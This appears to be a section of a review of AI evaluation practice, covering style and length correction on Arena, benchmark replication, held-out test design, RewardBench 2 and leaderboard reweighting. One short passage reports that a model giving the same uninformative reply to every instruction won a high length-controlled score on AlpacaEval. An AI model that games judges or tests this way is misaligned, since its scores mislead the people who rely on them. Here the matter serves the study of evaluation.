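*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an exception: the leaderboard for chatbots with web search would default to uncorrected ratings, because style had different effects there. Arena publishes both corrected and uncorrected ratings for text, vision, search and documents.

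### Is length a bias or part of a good answer?

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For instance, if one chatbot happened to get easier questions than another, question difficulty would confound a comparison of their ratings. A mediator is a step between cause and outcome. Length fits this description better, since the chatbot determines the length of its answer, and that length influences the vote.

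Adjusting a score for a confounder removes an error, but adjusting it for a mediator removes one of the ways a model affects its readers. The second adjustment makes the score a better measure of quality only if readers should not be affected that way.

Scores should be corrected for length, the argument goes, because length is easy to change. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw win rate from 50% to 64.3% without making it more capable. Users who want longer answers can ask for them, so a leaderboard that helps people choose a model arguably shouldn't reward longer default answers. And if long answers win automatically, developers have a reason to make every answer long, even to simple questions.

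Longer answers may win because they say more, which is a reason to leave the effect of length in the score. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into desirability, which is related to trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. The paper represents information mass by conditional entropy, roughly the amount of content that can't be predicted from the question. It tests the split on AlpacaEval's instructions by varying each part while holding the other fixed. If information is part of quality, a score that holds length constant discards some of what it should measure.

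However, conditional entropy doesn't measure usefulness. A digression is hard to predict from the question, so it would count as added information without helping the reader.

LMSYS acknowledges that its method can penalize real improvements in quality. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute part of that improvement to length and deduct it from the scores of models that reason step by step.

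Votes alone can't show why readers prefer longer answers. If readers prefer 200-word answers with six relevant facts to 100-word answers with three, they may want the extra facts, or they may only like the look of a thorough answer. The votes and the length coefficient would be the same in both cases. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the two explanations by changing an answer's length while keeping its content fixed.

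### What recent votes add

In the RSI Arena experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors compared the chatbots blind, and Huang, Wang and colleagues rated them with Arena's method. After the first round, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and trained it further for a second round.

The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round, which makes length look extremely powerful. Yet its estimated coefficient was modest.

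| Votes (95% interval in brackets) | Length | Bold text | List items | Headers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| RSI Arena, first round | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) |
| RSI Arena, second round | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |

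This is probably because the better chatbots also tended to write longer answers with more formatting, so the regression attributes many of those wins to the chatbots themselves or to their formatting. The estimates are also imprecise, since the two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. On Arena itself, which has far more votes, LMArena (2025) found style coefficients fairly stable over time, but applying one site's coefficients to another still looks risky.

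Between the rounds, the median answer from the chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's own version of the model to 35 points below. Length alone could not have caused that rise if the correction had removed its whole benefit, so either the longer answers were more useful, which is plausible given that the old ones had about 45 words, or the correction was too weak.

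The corrected ratings can also differ from users' preferences. In a set of extra second-round matches, NVIDIA's version won 39 of 65 against the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained, and lost 18. With style control, their ratings were nearly level, at 1,061 and 1,054. Someone choosing between the two would get their answers at their actual lengths, so the raw votes are the better guide to which one that person would prefer. The corrected ratings are more useful for judging whether Astra's training matched NVIDIA's in substance, if length and formatting don't count as substance.

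### Which features count as style?

The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive French-language votes on it. Their fullest correction, for 13 features including length, formatting, readability and vocabulary, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

They then compared the raw and corrected rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected ones measured capability better. This is a more direct test of whether correction improves a human ranking than the AlpacaEval result, which was about how well an automatic judge agreed with people. The correction may still be useful, because the external benchmarks may not cover everything that makes an answer good.

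An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the other features. An answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied, by a measure that depends little on length, had 16.8% higher odds. But varied vocabulary can be a sign of good writing, so a rating that removes its effect may measure quality less accurately than the raw rating.

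*SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, treats length and formatting as possible confounders. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adds loading time to these. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emoji and to how positive an answer sounds, although Arena notes that positive answers may also be better. In May 2026, Arena began correcting some of its votes for two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model answered the earlier turns of the conversation.

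The case for correction is strongest for features that are not part of the answer, such as loading time and screen position. It is much weaker for vocabulary, and length falls somewhere in between.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and corrected rankings side by side. If a new training method improves only the raw score, the gain probably comes from length or formatting, or from the content that goes with them. If it improves only the corrected score, users may not prefer the new model's answers.

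### Flaws that have nothing to do with length

Correcting for one quirk does not fix a judge's other weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval for a model that gives the same uninformative reply to every instruction. The best verified score at the time was 57.5%. The model's raw win rate was 76.9%, so the length correction raised its score by almost 10 points.

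### Automatic judges in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare versions of a system, as Fein and colleagues did with their probe, but there are many other benchmarks for ranking new chatbots. The 20 benchmarks that Huang, Wang and colleagues chose for RSI Arena do not include AlpacaEval, though they include other chat tests with model judges, such as Arena-Hard v2 and WildBench v2.

WildBench ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.95. A summary of progress on 12 capability benchmarks correlated with human ratings at 0.73. But changes in that summary between the two rounds had no clear relation to changes in human ratings (correlation −0.19), though ten chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate one. As with RewardBench, benchmarks that rank different models fairly well may be of little use for judging a change to one model.

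Agreement with human votes may not be enough either. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank chatbots using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. If those models have learned to favor long or heavily formatted answers, as voters do, the rankings will reflect this unless Arena corrects them for style too.

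## Fresh and held-out test sets: construction and replication results

A corrected score still depends on the original items. Some researchers have instead rebuilt a benchmark from scratch and rerun existing models on the new items.

### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. For ImageNet, they followed the original procedure as closely as they could:

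1. They collected candidate images from Flickr, the photo site that ImageNet's designers had used, keeping to images uploaded in a similar period.
2. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select the ones that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its "selection frequency". The grids included some original ImageNet images for comparison.
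3. For each of the 1,000 classes, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.
4. They checked the result by hand and removed mistakes.

For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers did the labelling.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
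| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, but the models' rankings hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, which is evidence against overfitting by the later models. However, Recht and colleagues note that their results can't rule out a kind of overfitting that affects every model about equally.

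They suspected that the new images were slightly harder. To show how easily this could happen, they built a second test from the same pool of candidates, using the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequencies. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on this test than on the original, while on the matched test it was 11.8 points lower. Changing one filter therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and a few similar models.

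### A drop that came from the matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to the third step. They used coins to explain the problem. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and the coins in another are fair. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins will seem to match the first pile, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

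Selection frequencies based on ten workers are noisy in the same way. The Flickr pool contained more unclear images than ImageNet did, so if seven out of ten workers selected an image, its true selection frequency was more likely to be below 70% if it came from Flickr than if it came from ImageNet.

In a simplified model, the new test set is a mixture of properly matched images and images from the unfiltered pool. With n workers per image, the properly matched share is n / (n + α + β), where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. If α and β are both 2, the share is 71% with 10 workers and 91% with 40.

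Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new ratings per image. Workers selected 85.2% of the original images and 80.7% of the new ones, although the new images had scored slightly higher in the ratings used for matching. Correcting for this difference left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

This problem could affect preference pairs meant to be equal in quality but different in length. If the long responses in a pool are worse on average, and the designer pairs long and short responses with the same noisy quality rating, the long response in each pair will still tend to be worse. A model that prefers the short one may therefore be right. New ratings not used for matching would reveal the difference in quality. Matching on length is safe because word counts are exact.

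### Why the rankings held up

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why rankings survive a change in difficulty. Each image has a difficulty, and each classifier has a single level of skill, s. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

As before, Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Harder images raise μ and lower every score, but the classifier with more skill always scores higher.

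Describing a reward model with a length bias takes at least two numbers, one for discrimination and one for bias. Which of two such models scores higher can therefore depend on the mix of items, as with the original and debiased models in the invented example. ImageNet's stable rankings are good evidence of general progress in image recognition, but they provide little evidence about a method designed around one quirk.

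### Overfitting on Kaggle

A rebuilt test always differs a little from the original, which makes overfitting hard to isolate. Kaggle competitions avoid this problem by randomly splitting one test set into a public and a private part. The leaderboard shows only scores on the public part, and scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

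In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was under 2 points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five competitions had larger gaps. One of them had not split its data at random, and the other four had very little data. Of those four, one had a public test set of only 90 items, and another had about 4,000 items, all from seven people.

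Roelofs and colleagues also examined four of the largest competitions, one of which received more than 35,000 submissions. Even among the top 10% of submissions, public scores were at most about 1 point too high. A more sensitive test showed more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting.

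Preference benchmarks are much smaller. The first RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They also tend to publish several scores, whereas Kaggle participants competed on one. Allouah and Duchi, whose attacks exploited these multiple scores, argue that the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle may not apply to preference benchmarks.

### New school maths problems

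The best-known early replication for language models concerns GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The new problems were matched to GSM8K's in number of solution steps and size of answers.

Several checks suggest that the match was close. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. These were the five largest drops:

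| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Command | 44.7 | 38.3 | 6.5 |
| Xwin-Math-13B | 66.0 | 59.6 | 6.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept test problems out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. These results are for models available in mid-2024, when the best already scored above 95% on GSM8K.

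Memorised test problems explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was modest. Math-Shepherd had a large drop even though it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training gave the model information about how to solve GSM8K problems. They also suggest that developers can overfit by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

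GSM1k's close match to GSM8K is also a limitation. Every answer in GSM1k is a positive whole number, as are nearly all answers in GSM8K. A method that rounded each answer to a positive whole number could score higher on both tests without getting better at maths.

### Choosing a held-out test for a targeted method

A fresh test set with the same quirk as the original benchmark can't show that a method relies on that quirk, so the right held-out test depends on which explanation of the method's score the developers want to rule out.

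| Held-out design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample, same procedure | Lucky selection | Better discrimination, a removed bias or a reversed bias |
| Private or rotating items, same design | Lucky selection and memorised answers | The same three explanations |
| Items written after a cutoff date | Memorised answers, and lucky selection if the method was final by then | The same three, plus a change in difficulty |
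| Separate aligned, matched and reversed items | A reversed bias, or a gain that came only from less bias | Lucky selection, if developers tuned on these items |
| Contrast sets that change one feature | A remaining or reversed preference for that feature | Whether judgement improved on ordinary responses |
| Independently built test of the same construct | A gain that depends on how the first test was built | Quirks that both tests share |

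*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), an example of the first design, describes a method for developing written guidance for a model that judges responses. The researchers developed the guidance on 100 items from each of five parts of RewardBench 2 and tested it on the remaining 1,263. This split protects well against choosing guidance that scored well by chance. But if the wrong responses in one part share a telltale feature, guidance that describes the feature will also work on the held-out items.

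Using only test items published after a cutoff date works best against memorisation. In 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones. For a debiasing method, the relevant cutoff is the date its developers fixed the settings, because they may have learned about the quirk long after the underlying model finished training.

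A contrast set consists of small groups of items that differ by a single edit. Some edits, such as putting part of a response in bold, should leave the verdict unchanged, while others, such as inserting a factual error into the better response, should reverse it. A set needs both kinds because a model that ignored the responses would pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same.

To test a method that targets length, a designer could take new prompts, each with a right and a wrong response, and write a short and a long version of each response. Each prompt then gives one aligned pair, one reversed pair and two matched pairs. Having two different people or models write the long versions would help, since a single writer's habits could become a new clue.

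New versions of old test items are not independent tests. RM-Bench changes the style and length of responses, ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench covers other languages, but all three use prompts from the first RewardBench. Developers who tuned a method on RewardBench have therefore already used the prompts in all three.

### RewardBench 2 as a worked case

*RewardBench 2* describes a more independent test. The first RewardBench took many of its prompts from existing benchmarks. About 70% of the prompts in the new test are previously unreleased questions people had asked chatbots, and its designers checked for overlap with 20 common benchmarks. Most items have one right response and three wrong ones.

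| Part | Items | Right response | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt | Answer slightly altered prompts |
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate, according to two language models | Inaccurate, often because a model was told to add subtle errors |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, fully or in part | Comply |
| Maths | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Follows an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the rule |
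| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | Invalid answers |

The designers took some care to avoid quirks. For precise instructions, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, as they mostly do in RM-Bench. The designers found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, so most parts of the benchmark use responses from many models.

Other quirks remain. Reward models detected deliberately planted errors more easily than natural ones. In the safety part, the correct response always refuses at least part of the request, so a general preference for refusals would raise the score. The patterned model's shift towards refusals, which RM-Bench exposed, could have raised its score here.

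Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the original, but much of the drop comes from the format rather than from overfitting. RewardBench 2 compares the right response with three wrong ones instead of one. One reward model that the designers trained scored 85.9% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RewardBench 2. A model that wins 85.9% of comparisons with a single wrong response should beat three wrong responses 63% of the time if the comparisons are independent. They probably aren't, since all three involve the same right response. If each response's score has its own normally distributed noise, the figure is about 71%. The format alone could therefore explain most of this model's drop, although the two benchmarks also differ in content.

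The designers report some more direct evidence of tuning, which is that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the designers' own. Other developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench, but those models also came from many teams with different methods, which alone could weaken the agreement.

### How well RewardBench 2 predicts use

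To test best-of-N selection, the designers had a chatbot write 16 answers to each prompt and let 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The designers then used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot by reinforcement learning. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

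| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Chatbot after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the chatbot, high score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same model family as the chatbot, lower score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Different model family, highest score | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The designers attribute the poor training result in the last row to a mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot, which they had built from different versions of Llama. The problem did not show up in scores on other benchmarks either.

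A debiasing method usually keeps the same underlying model, so this mismatch should not affect a before-and-after comparison. However, nine well-matched reward models scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and the chatbots they produced all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Very low scores did predict poor training results, but among reasonably good reward models, a 2-point gain on the benchmark barely helps predict how well training will go.

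The high correlation for best-of-N selection also depends on having a wide range of models. The correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.7 among those nine and about 0.35 without the weakest. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but best-of-N results also seem to be a weak guide to small differences.

### Should test items be private?

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works roughly this way, with secret questions but published specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

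Test questions are harder to keep secret with AI because testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to its developer's servers, where the company could keep a copy. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing items regularly. Zhang and colleagues kept some finished GSM1k problems in reserve in case the others leaked, and promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

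Private tests require trust in whoever runs them. Scale AI, whose researchers built GSM1k, runs private leaderboards and sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues worry that the company's training data and tests could share patterns, which would give its customers an advantage. Outsiders can't check for this without seeing the test items.

Their proposal is based on case studies and economic theory, with no new measurements, and it deals mainly with leaked answers. Even if the answers stay private, developers can learn from a public design which quirks to expect. For example, anyone who reads how RewardBench 2's safety items work can guess that refusals will win. But critics can also notice the quirk by reading the design, so keeping the design secret would probably do more harm than good. Operators of private tests could help by publishing the scores of simple rules, such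 as always choosing the shortest response, because outsiders can't calculate those scores.

Truong and colleagues also discuss a theoretical result that, under some conditions, people spread their effort more evenly if they know the evaluator will pick one of two sets of scoring weights at random. In the invented example, an operator could choose at random between 30% and 70% aligned pairs. Always picking the shorter response would then score 50% on average, and the debiased model's average gain would be 2 points.

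### How many items a 2-point gain needs

The calculation should use the fact that both versions of a model answer the same items. Only items that exactly one version gets right affect the comparison. If D is the share of such items and δ is the true difference in accuracy, the number of items needed is about:

n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 2-point gain, δ is 0.02.

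| Items that exactly one version gets right | Items needed to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 970 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 30% | 5,880 |

If the two versions answered different sets of items, each set would need about 8,000 items at an accuracy of around 70%.

Debiasing methods need fairly large tests because they correct some wrong choices but make some right ones wrong. The invented debiased model loses 12 points on aligned pairs and gains 16 on reversed ones, a net gain of 2 points on a test with equal numbers of each. D is therefore at least 14%, and the test needs at least 2,740 pairs.

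RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items, but its overall score weights its six parts equally, regardless of size. If D is the same in each part, the score is about as precise as one from 1,290 equally weighted items. It could then reliably detect a 2-point gain only if D were below about 7%.

Several comparisons based on one prompt provide less information than the same number from separate prompts. RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts give 11,943 comparisons. If differences between the two versions correlate at 0.3 within a prompt, those comparisons provide about as much information as 3,500 independent ones.

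Testing the competing explanations directly can take far fewer items. In the invented example, better discrimination would raise accuracy on matched pairs by 8.9 points, and removing the bias would raise it by 0.3. With D at 20%, detecting the 8.9-point gain would take about 190 matched pairs, while detecting the 0.3-point gain would take more than 170,000.

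## Public leaderboards: how rankings move under reweighting, and what developers tuned for

Most leaderboards combine results on many kinds of task into one score. Reweighting, or changing how much each kind counts, can reorder the models even when every test item stays the same. On Arena, users unintentionally set the weights, because a topic counts for more when more people ask about it.

### When two models change places

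Suppose model A gets 80% of coding tasks and 60% of writing tasks right, while model B gets 70% and 75%. If coding has weight w and writing has the rest, their overall scores are:

A = 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w

B = 70w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 5w

The models tie when w is 0.6. In general, they tie when w equals B's lead on writing divided by the sum of the two leads, which here is 15 / (15 + 10).

| Weight on coding | Model A | Model B |
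|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| 60% | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| 80% | 76.0 | 71.0 |

If one model led in both categories, no weights could reverse the order. In the invented example, the debiased reward model and the original swapped ranks when aligned pairs made up 57% of the test, because each was better on a different kind of pair.

The weights also affect what is worth tuning for. With 30% of the weight on coding, A is 7.5 points behind. Its developer could close the gap by gaining either 10.7 points on writing or 25 points on coding.

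### Arena's rankings by topic

Jung, Lee and colleagues (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They used language models to sort the prompts into 53 categories and corrected some by hand. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming. More than 1,000 were only greetings such as "hi there", and users still picked a winner for 79% of these.

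The researchers then ranked the models by win rate within each category and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for web page development and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

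Some of this variation is noise. Each model had only about 70 decisive votes per category on average, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The lowest of 53 correlations will also tend to be lower than its true value.

Noise can't explain the most extreme case, though. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in maths. It won 138 maths comparisons and lost 30, a win rate more than 8 standard errors above its win rate elsewhere. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 standard errors, even among some 2,800 combinations of model and category.

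Even in the right category, votes may not measure the right skill. When only one of a pair of maths answers was correct, according to two language models, users chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, users still picked a winner in 56% of cases. Minimax-m1 ranked first in maths by votes but fourth by accuracy.

### Doesn't every combined score behave this way?

The two-model example needs no data, so a reader could fairly object that any score with several parts depends on its weights. Evidence is needed to show how far real rankings move when the weights change, and whether they move further than sampling error would explain.

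Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, address this objection directly. They argue that if one general ability drove all the scores, reasonable changes to the weights would barely affect the ranking. Large moves would therefore be evidence that models have different strengths. They tested 304 models on a Chinese-language benchmark of 207,843 items and ranked them under three weightings:

- a general one, with 40% on language and 20% on reasoning
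- a professional one, with 60% on education, medicine, finance and law
- a reasoning one, with 50% on reasoning and maths and 20% on agent tasks

The largest change in a model's rank across the three weightings averaged 11.4 places. Almost a quarter of the models moved by at least 20 places, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from first under the general weighting to 12th under the reasoning weighting. On two older Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CLUE, the average largest change was about 5 places.

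An average shift of 11.4 places is fairly small in a table of 304 models, at less than 4% of its length. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the middle of the table has about a dozen models for every point of score, so a model there could move 11 places by gaining or losing about one point.

To save money, ReLE normally tests each model on only some of the items, so Fang and colleagues checked whether this sampling caused the movement in rankings. When they ran 50 models on the full set, the average move was still 10.8 places. They conclude that about 95% of the movement reflects real differences between models. But it is unclear whether the 10.8 places are out of 50 models or all 304, and the shift would be far larger if they are out of 50.

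ReLE's own figures are also hard to reconcile. The average correlation between its 22 abilities is only 0.26. By a rough calculation, reweighting such loosely related abilities should move rankings by 30 places or more among 304 models, well above ReLE's figure of 11.4. ReLE is decent evidence that weights matter, but that figure is a poor estimate of how much they matter.

### How one penalty can dominate a score

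A scoring rule can give some tasks far more weight than others even if nobody chose the weights. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this in SWE-fficiency, which asks AI agents to make real software run faster. For each of its 498 tasks, the benchmark divides the agent's speedup by that of an expert's solution, so a ratio of 1 means the agent matched the expert.

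SWE-fficiency combines the ratios with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/ratio. Ratios below 0.001 count as 0.001. Matching the expert on a task adds 1 to the sum, while a complete failure can add 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and had a ratio of 0.001 on the last would score 498 / 1,497, or 0.33, instead of 1.

In the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the score's weight. They then rescored the same work with the floor raised from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum.

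| Model behind the submission | Official rank | Rank with the new floor | Tasks on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 4 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 38 |

Six of the eight ranks changed, and 8 of the 28 pairs of submissions swapped order. Chen and colleagues don't claim that 0.5 is the right floor. A company that cares most about avoiding terrible results might reasonably prefer a harsh penalty.

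The official ranking was already uncertain. A single task carried 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, this alone implies a standard error of at least a third of the score, or about 0.075. Its official lead over GPT-5 was smaller, at 0.068 (0.225 to 0.157). The new floor therefore changed what the score rewards and also made the score less dependent on a few failures.

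### Removing faulty tasks

Deleting a task is the simplest kind of reweighting, since it sets the task's weight to zero. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faulty tasks in 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. The agent reported major faults, such as wrong answers or missing instructions, in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks.

They also recomputed two coding leaderboards without the tasks the agent had flagged after reading records of earlier attempts. Human reviewers checked a sample of 25 major faults it had found this way in SWE-bench Verified and fully agreed with 23 of them.

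When the researchers removed every flagged task from SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries kept their places. Lower down, one entry rose eight places and another fell eight. But the entries that took places 4 to 15 had all originally scored between 74.8% and 77.4%. On 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error for a single score in that range is nearly 4 points, so sampling error could also easily have reordered them.

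The rank changes also depended on which faults the researchers counted. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, the entry that had risen eight places rose one, and the entry that had fallen eight fell two.

The ranking on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of agents that work through a command line, was less stable. Without the flagged tasks, the leader stayed first, but the second-placed entry fell to fifth and the seventh rose to second. With only the major faults removed, the top three kept their order.

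Average scores rose by nearly 10% on both benchmarks. That is weak evidence that the faults had caused scores to understate the models' abilities, because removing any set of hard tasks would also raise scores.

### First place is more fragile than the leading group

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked for the smallest change to the votes that would change a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing 5 carefully chosen votes or reversing 3 was enough to change which model ranked first.

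This is a worst case, and it mainly shows that the two leading models were almost tied. Random changes to the votes barely affected the ranking. When the researchers required one model to overtake another by more than their confidence intervals, it took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

In these studies, the leaders mostly stayed at or near the top after reweighting. SWE-bench Verified kept the same top three, and three of the top four SWE-fficiency submissions stayed in the top four. The clearest exception is in ReLE, where one model fell from first to 12th.

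Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which rankings became less stable as benchmarks covered more tasks. This is probably because a more varied test has more models that are best at something, so more pairs of models can change places when the tasks are reweighted. A narrow benchmark may have a steadier ranking only because it leaves out the tasks on which models differ.

A developer who reports that a new method ranks first could also report the coding weight at which it loses that place. A lead that disappears when coding counts for 35% of the score instead of 30% supports a much weaker claim than one that lasts until coding counts for 80%.

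### Choosing among private variants

Developers who know what a leaderboard rewards can tune for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how companies used Chatbot Arena, drawing on about 2 million votes and records of 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena allowed companies to test unreleased models under false names, and companies didn't have to publish the results. A company could test many variants and release only the one with the highest rating. Singh and colleagues counted 27 models that Meta tested this way between January and March 2025, and 10 that Google tested.

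Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. One passage puts the gain at about 100 rating points from testing 10 variants, and another at about 50 points from testing 20.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, rejected the larger figure, arguing that the gain in the original simulation depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would eventually remove it.

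The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a critique of the simulation, points out that the best of many variants may be lucky, better, or both. A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on luck. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. Larger gains require real differences between variants. To gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants, a company would need variants whose true ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points.

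LMArena believes a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the company wants to satisfy voters' preferences. But new votes correct only for luck. If a variant wins because voters like its formatting, new voters will probably like that formatting too.

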